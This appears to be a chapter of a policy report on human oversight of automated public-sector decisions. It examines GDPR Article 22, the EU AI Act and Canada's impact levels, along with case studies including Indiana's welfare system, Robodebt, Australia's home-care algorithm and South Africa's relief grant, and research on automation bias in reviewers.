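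The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. The last is the most important for governments, and Finnish Customs regards the new Finnish rules as such an authorisation. Anyone who relies on an exception must provide safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention.

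An agency cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an official click "confirm". In a review of cases, the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) found that processing can count as solely automated even when a person is involved.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It was the court's first ruling on Article 22, according to Research for Change's *Hidden Risks of Automated Decision-Making*. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have been accountable under Article 22, since a person was involved at the bank and SCHUFA supposedly made no decision.

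By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials almost always follow could count as an automated decision. The ruling's implications are less clear for someone whom software only puts in a slow queue. The official who eventually reads the file may ignore how it got there, so the software has delayed the decision but perhaps not changed it.

### The EU AI Act and Canada's impact levels

The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their use. AI counts as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), systems that only approve benefits are high-risk too. The Act largely excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so many of the coded systems that decide ordinary benefit claims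 probably fall outside it.

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). An agency that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). If taken seriously, these requirements would rule out an arrangement like Australia's, where aged-care assessors lack the authority to override the tool.

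The Act does not generally require a person to check each case. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes oversight in which people monitor only a system's overall results. In its example, software decides on pay rises, and the overseer makes sure that the results meet a set level of parity but never looks at individual employees. Such an overseer might notice that a housing program was refusing an unusual number of women, but would not find out why it had refused Nadia.

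These duties were due to apply to benefit systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates generally have to comply only after a significant change in their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that starts using AI in November 2027 to rank housing applicants could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

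Canada's federal government links human involvement more directly to the stakes. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the result helps place it at one of four impact levels. These range from level I, for decisions with little or no impact that are easy to reverse, to level IV, for those with very high and irreversible effects. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Duties such as outside review also become more demanding at higher levels.

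A scale like this deals with an obvious weakness of the German and Finnish tests, which is that a decision requiring no discretion can still ruin someone if the data are wrong. But the department assigns a level to each system, not to each person, and the same decision can affect people very differently. For example, most applicants might miss a holiday if a travel document is delayed, but one might miss the chance to see a dying parent.

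### Choosing before anyone has looked

The main objection to staged design is that sorting cases is itself a decision, and an agency makes it before anyone knows which cases are unusual. An official who knew that Nadia's husband had left would find her case easy, but sorting by complexity sends it to software because his departure isn't in her file.

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, give several reasons why Article 22 is hard to apply to staged designs. A process may include adequate human input for most people while software alone decides for the rest. An early automated step may also rule out some outcomes whatever an official does later, for example by sending a claim to a team that has no power to make emergency payments. They also ask whether a step is significant because it could harm someone or only once it has done so. They doubt that courts and regulators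 can find clear, fair and consistent answers for many real systems.

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, make a related criticism of laws that permit full automation only where officials have no discretion. They think it is almost impossible to clearly separate true discretion from the various kinds of openness in legal language, and they point out that designers have usually built their own interpretations into the software. Adding an official at the end may not help either, because that person may have neither the time nor the means to search all the databases again.

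One response, which the European Commission takes in its draft guidelines, is to regulate sorting as a decision. The Commission classes AI that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk, even though a person then decides whether there was fraud, because a flag can bring extra scrutiny, delay or suspension. It also classes AI that ranks applications for limited resources as high-risk, but not a system that only identifies the competent official or body. That distinction will be hard to maintain if the "competent" body is a fraud team, since a claimant sent there is likely to face a longer and less friendly process. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the guidelines are not binding while in draft, and the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026.

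Claimants can also be allowed to send their own cases to an official. German tax returns have a field where taxpayers can report circumstances they think an official should consider, and filling it in takes the relevant part of the return out of full automation. A benefits agency could ask everyone a simpler question, such as "Has anything changed in your household that our records may not show?" Nadia would probably answer yes. Some people will ask for an official without needing one, and others will misunderstand the question, but asking everyone depends less on claimants' confidence and legal knowledge than waiting for appeals does.

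Agencies can also divide cases by their consequences, which they often know in advance, so they have less need to predict who is unusual. Approve-only automation and Canada's levels are both based on this reasoning. Under this approach, Nadia's case would go to an official because the software was about to refuse her, whether or not her file looked complicated. This seems to be the best answer to the objection where wrongful refusals do much more harm than wrongful approvals, but it does nothing to speed up the slow queue.

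An agency could set a deadline for decisions and make provisional payments to anyone still waiting when it passes. The money would reach Nadia before her rent arrears became serious. Some of it would also go to people who turn out not to qualify, and reclaiming it would leave them in debt, as happened under the Dutch childcare scheme, which paid in advance and settled later. A safer version would let honest claimants keep the provisional payments and treat the loss as a cost of the agency's delays.

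Galetta and Hofmann put more weight on reasons. They want agencies to explain their decisions in detail, especially the information and data behind them, because human review and effective appeals depend on these explanations. If an agency tells Nadia only that her income is too high, she has to guess why. She would know what to correct if the agency explained that it had added her husband's salary because the register lists him at her address.

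## What happened when human checks were removed

The designs described above leave some decisions to officials, but several governments have removed a human check from a programme or launched a programme without one. Indiana removed the caseworker who looked after a family's file. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the staff who verified a person's income before demanding money back. Australia's home-care system kept its assessors but took away their power to change the result, and South Africa created a grant for which no official reviews ordinary applications.

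| Programme | Check removed or left out | What the government wanted | Measured effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana welfare, 2007–09 | One caseworker responsible for each family | Lower running costs, less fraud | Food assistance enrolment down 15% after a year | Cancelled contract, return of local caseworkers, years in court |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Staff who verified income | A$1.7bn in savings over five years | At least A$1.76bn in unlawful debts | A$751m in refunds, A$587m in agreed compensation |
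| Australian home care, since November 2025 | Assessors' power to change the funding level | Consistent results from limited funds | Nobody has measured the error rate | Review route due in January 2027 |
| South Africa's relief grant, since 2020 | An official who could hear an explanation | Fast payments to millions of people | No reliable count of wrongful refusals | Still in dispute after a 2025 court ruling |

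### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to process applications for food assistance, cash assistance and Medicaid. The ten-year contract was eventually worth about US$1.3 billion. Until then each family had a caseworker in a county office, who knew the file and could chase a missing payslip. Under the new system people applied online or by telephone and sent their documents to a central site, where whichever worker was free took the next task. State employees still made the final decision on eligibility, so the system was only partly automated. But if a document went missing, no single person knew that the family had sent it, and the state could close the case for failure to cooperate.

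The new system started in 12 counties in October 2007 and had reached 59 of the state's 92 by the following May. Complaints then halted the expansion, which made it possible to compare counties with and without the system. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) did this using linked records on nearly 3 million recipients. A recession was pushing up enrolment across the state, which could have hidden much of the damage if the study had looked only at the automated counties.

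One year after automation, enrolment was 15% lower in food assistance, 24% lower in cash assistance and 4% lower in Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. Wu and Meyer attribute most of the difference between the programmes to how hard it was to renew each benefit. The declines were larger in poorer counties and in the counties that switched first.

Economists sometimes defend a burdensome application process by arguing that only people who really need the money will put up with it. In Indiana this was roughly true of new applicants, since those the system kept out tended to be less needy. But among people already receiving benefits, the needier ones were more likely to drop out. This may be because a family in serious trouble can manage to apply once, perhaps with help, but then move or lose its phone and miss the renewal. Looking only at the average recipient could have hidden both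 effects.

The study does not show how many of the people who lost benefits were entitled to them. Some had presumably stopped qualifying, and a caseworker might have let their payments continue, but ineligibility is unlikely to have jumped suddenly only in the automated counties. The harder problem is isolating the effect of removing caseworkers, because Indiana also moved the paperwork to a distant site and made people rely on call centres. Wu and Meyer's estimates cover all these changes together. Lost paperwork might have done nearly as much harm even if the state had kept its caseworkers.

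Indiana cancelled the contract in October 2009. The replacement system kept the online and telephone services but brought back local caseworkers and face-to-face help. The state and IBM sued each other, and after almost a decade the courts left IBM owing the state about US$78 million. Medicaid enrolment stayed down after the state scrapped the old system, so restoring caseworkers was not enough to bring back the people who had left.

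### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that reclaimed welfare payments by comparing people's reported earnings with their tax records. Staff had made this comparison for years. When the figures disagreed, a compliance officer looked at the case and could ask the employer for payslips. Officers handled about 20,000 cases a year. The new scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, instead sent people a letter asking them to explain the difference online. At its busiest, it sent about 20,000 letters a week. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, software calculated a debt by averaging their annual income.

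Averaging produced errors because benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, while the tax office had only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. Suppose an allowance pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. Liam is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives A$500 in each. He then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight, reports it and stops claiming. His income for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000.

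The software spreads that income over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. On that income Liam would have been entitled to only

A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$75

The software calculates that the government overpaid him by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was unemployed. He owes nothing but gets a demand for A$5,525, and the department often added a 10% fee to such demands. The calculation would have been right for somebody who earned the same amount every fortnight, so the false debts went mainly to people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

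In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Social security law did not allow the government to raise debts from averaged income alone. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had said so in 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention the problem. The Commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

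People caught the error while the scheme was running. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in a higher court. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

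By then the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It had to refund that money and cancel the remaining debts. In 2020 it also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second claim, subject to the Federal Court's approval. The Royal Commission found that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had left the government about A$565 million worse off by the end of 2022, before the second settlement.

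An officer who asked Liam's employer for payslips would have seen that he earned nothing while he was claiming. But before 2015, staff sometimes averaged income by hand when they could find no better evidence, and averaging continued after the department put staff back into parts of the process in 2017. Human checks helped only if the department required staff to find out what a person had actually earned.

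### Australia's home-care algorithm

The third programme, Support at Home, involves the newest dispute and the least settled facts. It pays for care in older Australians' own homes. It began on 1 November 2025 and has eight levels of ongoing funding. In the first year, level 3 was worth about A$22,000 a year and level 4 about A$30,000. At A$100 an hour, the difference pays for about an hour and a half of care a week.

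The digital tool that assessors fill in, introduced earlier, is the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). About 24% of assessments take place by telephone, and one for a person with complex needs can take up to three hours. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a collection of internal documents released under freedom of information law, the algorithm then works in three layers:

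- It identifies what the person can and cannot do.
- It considers how well the person's existing support already meets those needs.
- It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

The third layer consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that estimate how much each factor adds. This layer is therefore closer to a prediction, although officials call the algorithm rules-based. The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, spell out the first two layers but not the equations.

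In the department's 2022 trial of the tool, in which actors played the older people, assessors could override the result. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government decided to remove this power in the run-up to its 2024–25 budget, The Medical Republic reported. Since November 2025, assessors have been able to depart from the tool only to recommend certain other kinds of care, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. They may not move someone from level 3 to level 4. The software still has the override function, which prompts assessors for a reason when they use it. The department planned to monitor its use and contact assessment organisations that went beyond the guidance.

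This change saves hardly any staff time. The assessor still conducts the interview, and the government has signed A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments, according to the Australian National Audit Office. In the review formula from the section on costs, c and d are close to zero here, because the assessor has already seen the person and could change the level in a few minutes. Removing the override therefore makes sense only if assessors make too many good results worse, or if the government can't afford the levels they would choose.

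The department argues that both were true of the old system. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of access to home support, told the inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of home-care packages were approved at the highest of the four levels then in use, but as many as 60% were in some jurisdictions. He also said that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

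Differences in need probably don't explain the whole gap between 25% and 60%, but these are raw approval rates, which do not compare people with similar needs. A jurisdiction would likely approve more people at the top level if its population were older, or if its queue were so long that people were much frailer by the time they were assessed. The rates also don't show which jurisdictions were right. A uniform tool would save money that others need more if the jurisdictions with high rates were overgenerous. But if those with low rates were turning down people who needed more help, a tool that brought everyone into line with them would spread the mistake. The unspent money is also ambiguous, because people may leave funds unused when they can't find a carer or are saving for an emergency.

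### The assessors' objections

Critics' first objection is that the tool ignores much of what assessors learn. Assessors can type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, another senior official, said using them would not be practical and that they help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. But the plan has to fit within a funding level that the notes do not affect. Officials also said the trials had shown how much assessors valued these fields.

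Suppose Joan can dress herself, but it takes her an hour and she has fallen twice doing it. If the question on the form is only whether she can dress without help, the truthful answer is yes. The assessor can describe the falls in a note, but the note will not change Joan's level. An assessor who wants to help her may be tempted to tick "no". That would bring discretion back out of sight and spoil the data the department uses to improve the algorithm. If assessors could openly override the tool and give a written reason, the department would at least see where they disagree with it.

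Complaints reached parliament within months. In *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, a letter dated 20 February 2026, a group of crossbench MPs told the minister that many constituents were having difficulty with the new assessment system. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had asked for more support, and said he was increasingly concerned that assessors could not override the result. *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, reports that assessors, providers and families have criticised the tool since its first day for producing blatantly wrong results. These cases are good evidence that some results seem indefensible to people who know the person assessed. They don't show how common such results are, because people are unlikely to write to an MP about an assessment they think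 is right.

A more technical criticism, made in an article in the trade publication Aged Care Insite, is that each questionnaire feeding the algorithm has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines them. If three questionnaires each give the right answer for 90% of people and their errors are independent, all three will be right for only about 73%. Fewer than the remaining 27% would get the wrong funding, because many errors are too small to change the funding level. More seriously, according to the article, no study has tested how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need.

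The department usually replies that it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a 2023 trial. It had asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review those data, but only to judge whether they were fit for building a classification system. The review did not cover whether the tool would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry assumed that the system would at first work alongside existing funding assessments, and advised that it was prudent to run such systems for a period before letting them determine funding. It also warned the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

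The trial data were also limited in some areas. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for using them. That is a small sample for learning how incontinence combines with dementia, poor mobility or living alone. The department has since revised the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. But more assessments help to test accuracy only if somebody has established the right funding level for the people assessed.

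The department has also suggested that wrong results come from what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had "missed the point". Assessors and the algorithm probably both cause mistakes, but the remedies differ. A delegate (the official who formally makes the decision) can request a correction within 42 days if an assessor entered Joan's mobility score wrongly, but there is no entry to correct if every answer is right and the level is still wrong for her.

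### Why 24 out of 181 is not an error rate

Someone who disagrees with a decision has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Officials told the Senate inquiry that they had registered about 800 requests since November 2025 and completed 181 reviews, 24 of which changed the decision. The tool's overall error rate could be far higher or lower than the 13% of completed reviews that led to a change.

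People with a wrong result are more likely than others to ask for a review, which pushes the figure up, but many of them never ask, as with any appeal. If the 800 requests came from 100,000 decisions and the unfinished reviews go the same way as the finished ones, about 106 decisions would change. The same review figures would fit an error rate of 0.1% if everyone with a wrong result had asked for a review, or 10% if only about one in a hundred had.

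The 181 completed reviews may not be typical of the 800 requests, since simple mistakes are often quicker to settle. The requests also covered decisions by assessment organisations in general, not just funding levels.

The Rules also limit what reviewers can change, because they fix the criteria for each level. A reviewer can correct a wrong answer but will presumably confirm a level that follows from correct answers, even if it fits the person badly. An unchanged decision may therefore mean only that the department ran its algorithm properly, and Joan would count as one of the 157 people whose result was "right".

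A random audit of a few hundred assessments could measure the tool's error rate if two clinicians visited each person without knowing the tool's result or each other's. Two are needed because clinicians disagree. If they choose different levels for 20% of people, nobody should expect the tool to match either one every time. The audit would show how often the tool assigns a lower level than both clinicians, and whether this happens more to particular groups, such as people with dementia.

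### The inquiries of 2026

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The government maintained that the new system was faster and fairer. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said there was a lot of misinformation about the system and that it had handled around 250,000 assessments in the first half of the year, according to Aged Care Insite.

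*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by early July the Senate had passed an opposition Bill for a human override, which the governing Labor Party opposed. To become law, the Bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Rae promised that the government would create its own mechanism for contested results, while the opposition said that only legislation would guarantee a human review.

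The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes. Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. Public information did not adequately explain how an older person's answers led to a result, and the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and the other for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

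A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could scrutinise it. That is true in principle, because anyone who has a regression equation can check it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

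The report strongly supports the claim that people cannot understand or effectively challenge their results. But the Ombudsman did not test accuracy, so the tool may be more or less accurate than the assessors it overrules. The department again cited its 22,000 trial assessments, and the Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman wants a law that lets delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. A Senate committee's interim report in November similarly recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The department only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation and pointed instead to a narrower process for complex cases. The government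 expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, which is due to report in the first half of that year.

The word "exceptional" could exclude most of the people the critics have in mind. Joan's case, for example, isn't exceptional. If the tool puts one person in 20 a level too low, 500,000 assessments a year would produce 25,000 such errors, mostly for people with ordinary combinations of arthritis, falls and loneliness. If reconsidering each case took two hours, the work would need about 30 full-time officials, a small expense beside contracts worth A$300 million a year. The government is probably reluctant more because of what those officials would decide than because of their cost.

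### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with almost no income. It pays R370 a month, about US$20. People apply online, and every month software checks each person against tax, unemployment insurance and other records, and checks how much money came into their bank account. If more than R624 came in, the software treats the person as having too much income.

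Bank records are a poor measure of income. Suppose Thandi's brother sends her R400 for her children's school shoes, and a neighbour repays R300 that Thandi had lent her. Her account shows R700, so she loses the grant although she has earned nothing. An official could clear this up with one question. But she cannot submit new evidence on appeal, so the appeal repeats the same faulty check.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that several of the grant's regulations were unlawful and unconstitutional, including online-only applications, the broad definition of income and the reliance on bank checks. The government then sought leave to appeal, which in South Africa ordinarily suspends an order until the courts have dealt with the appeal. Even if the groups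 win on every point, a person will not check every application, because the grant has millions of applicants. Without software, the government could hardly have launched it within weeks during a pandemic.

### Which harms an official could have prevented

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* presents Robodebt and the home-care tool as part of a series of Australian attempts to replace fallible human judgement with something more consistent. The comparison fairly describes what governments promised, but the two programmes went wrong in different ways. Imagining an official back in each programme, with everything else unchanged, helps show the difference.

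In Robodebt, that official would have helped only by refusing to average people's income. The central fault was an unlawful method, and the best time to stop it was in 2014, when the department's lawyers had already objected and nobody had yet received a letter. Staff who followed instructions, as the Dutch tax officials did when they applied the all-or-nothing rule, would have produced the same debts more slowly. The slower pace would still have limited the damage, because at 20,000 cases a year the old process would have needed more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people.

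Australia's automated jobseeker sanctions followed an unlawful process and left out human judgement. The amended law required an official to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, so fixing the code alone could not have made the decisions lawful. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025), the agencies accepted all seven recommendations, which included correcting automation errors quickly.

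Bad data caused much of the harm in South Africa, where bank deposits were used as a measure of income. Better data would have protected some people, but banks can't distinguish a gift for school shoes from a wage, so applicants also need a way to explain their deposits. In Indiana, many families needed somebody to find a lost document or tell them what was missing. Staff could have done this without any power to depart from the rules. Reliable document tracking and a rule against closing a case while papers are unprocessed might have prevented a good part of the losses, as a similar rule would have in New Zealand.

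Home care is the clearest case of staff lacking the authority to overrule a tool. If the critics are right about how often the tool's result replaces an assessor's sound judgement, restoring the override would help directly, but it would not add any money. Suppose a fixed budget of A$30 million pays for 1,000 people at level 4, and assessors move 100 of them up to level 5, which costs about A$10,000 a year more for each person. The extra A$1 million would have paid for about 33 other people at level 4, who must now wait for a place. Assessors who meet only the people they assess won't see those 33. If the tool's results are low mainly because the government has set the levels to fit its budget, an override would move the shortage to the waiting list, and only parliament could end it, by paying for more care.

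## Whether human reviewers correct automated errors

Letting officials override automated results helps only if they correct the wrong ones and leave the right ones alone. Governments often assume they will. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state laws.

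Green (2022) made the best-known case against this assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk tools used in US criminal courts and in child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these approaches requires.

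He also thinks the policies do harm by making bad software easier to adopt. Suppose an agency wants to buy a fraud-detection program that is wrong about four in ten of the people it flags. Legislators object, and the agency replies that an investigator will review every flag. If the investigator then upholds nearly all of them, claimants are no better off, but the agency has won approval for a program legislators would otherwise have rejected. When the errors come to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the investigator.

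Under Green's alternative, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for important decisions would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. Green would reject an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even if a person checked every result.

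An agency could gather some of this evidence fairly cheaply. It might take 400 old claims with known correct outcomes, attach a wrong software result to 100 of them, and have officials review them all under normal time limits. Suppose the officials correct 40 of the 100 wrong results and wrongly change 9 of the 300 right ones. They would remove more errors than they added in the test, but real software might be wrong in only 5% of claims. At that rate, the same officials would correct 20 errors and introduce about 28 in every 1,000 claims. The agency therefore has to measure both rates and apply them to the error rate it expects in practice. Officials may also be more careful when they know they are being tested, so it would be better to include the test claims unannounced in their ordinary work.

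Agencies usually publish much less than this. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, particularly its entry for a rule-based program that helps caseworkers decide who may receive welfare. The entry describes the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure, and states that the city has done two impact assessments. Under Green's proposal, the city would also have to show that caseworkers notice the program's mistakes.

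Green's proposal makes the right comparison by asking agencies to show that an algorithm improves human decisions, but officials working without software have never had to pass such a test. If they wrongly refuse 10% of claimants, and software with mediocre reviewers would wrongly refuse 6%, then 4 more in every 100 claimants are wrongly refused for as long as approval takes.

### Accepting, rejecting and choosing when to follow

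*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm, or may act on a false alarm despite evidence against it. In the studies it cites, complex tasks and time pressure made people rely on software too much, while having to answer to others for the decision made them rely on it less.

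People can also reject correct advice. After seeing a program make a mistake, some stop using it even when the evidence shows it is more accurate than they are, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This seems to be more common in predictions about how people will behave, where even a good program is often wrong. In the review formula from the section on costs, automation bias lowers s, the share of software errors that reviewers correct, and algorithm aversion raises f, the share of correct results that they wrongly change.

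A reviewer may also follow advice selectively, trusting it more when it fits a stereotype. Suppose software recommends refusing 100 migrants and 100 people born in the country, and is wrong about 20 in each group. An official who finds the refusals of migrants more plausible might correct 5 of the errors about migrants and 15 of the others. This would leave 15 migrants wrongly refused, compared with 5 people born in the country, though the software was equally accurate for both groups. The overall correction rate would not reveal the problem, because an official who treated both groups alike could also correct half of all the errors.

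De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool's recommendations more often, and both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those who were told it came from an algorithm followed it no more than those who were told it came from an expert.

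A second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal. The civil servants may also have guessed what the survey was about, or taken more care over it than they would at work with people waiting.

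These results show that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert, but they do not rule out automation bias, because people who believe both too readily would produce the same results. To learn whether reviewers correct errors, researchers need cases in which the software is known to be wrong.

### Call screeners shown the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses official records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the child's estimated risk of removal from home reached 18, a screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. Because of a technical fault, some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss a family's previous contact with the authorities and show too low a score.

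The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores screeners had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. They analysed about 11,800 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Screeners often noticed when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The screeners seem to have chosen well, since the investigators accepted for services more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the rest.

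The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval to close a case, they still had the family investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all families who triggered the requirement. The 57% is not an error rate, because the caller's account will sometimes have justified an investigation whatever the score.

The evidence is mixed on whether the screeners ignored the tool. If they did, its errors could hardly have misled them. After the tool arrived, screeners investigated a larger share of the highest-risk families (71%, up from 58%) and a smaller share of low-risk ones. Yet they investigated the highest-risk families about equally often even when the displayed score was far too low, so the score cannot have made much difference to those families. Introducing the tool may instead have led screeners to study families'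 records more carefully.

The study also tests only one kind of error, in which the tool used faulty copies of records that screeners could look up correctly in another system. If the official records had themselves been wrong, as they were for Nadia, both systems would have shown the same mistake. The study also cannot show how well screeners correct a model that has the right data but still gives the child the wrong score, because the researchers treated the recalculated score as the right one.

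### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) also measured what happened to the children. They ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years, while the rest had no score displayed. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

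The score came from several hundred facts about the family, mostly its past contact with child protection. It did not reflect the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Workers did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children whose teams could see the score went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with abuse and neglect. A combined index of these visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Visits involving injuries fell by 21%, or about 34 per 1,000 children, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71 fewer to 3 more. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the method of combining them, though several other methods gave similar results. This is good evidence of a benefit, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

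The teams did this without investigating more families overall or giving more attention to children with high scores, so they seem to have chosen cases better on other grounds. Among children whose families they did not investigate, later harm was lower when the score was available, which suggests that they had become better at recognising safe homes. In the cases they did investigate, they found an existing injury about 11% of the time when the score was available, compared with 6% when it was not.

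Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. When teams could see the score, they were somewhat more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to distinguish recent events from old ones. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. The researchers suggest that the score summarised the family's history, so workers could spend more effort on what had changed. This is consistent with the findings from Pennsylvania, where screeners also chose better after the tool arrived without simply obeying it. Grimon and Mills could not rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, would have prompted workers to think harder about a family's past.

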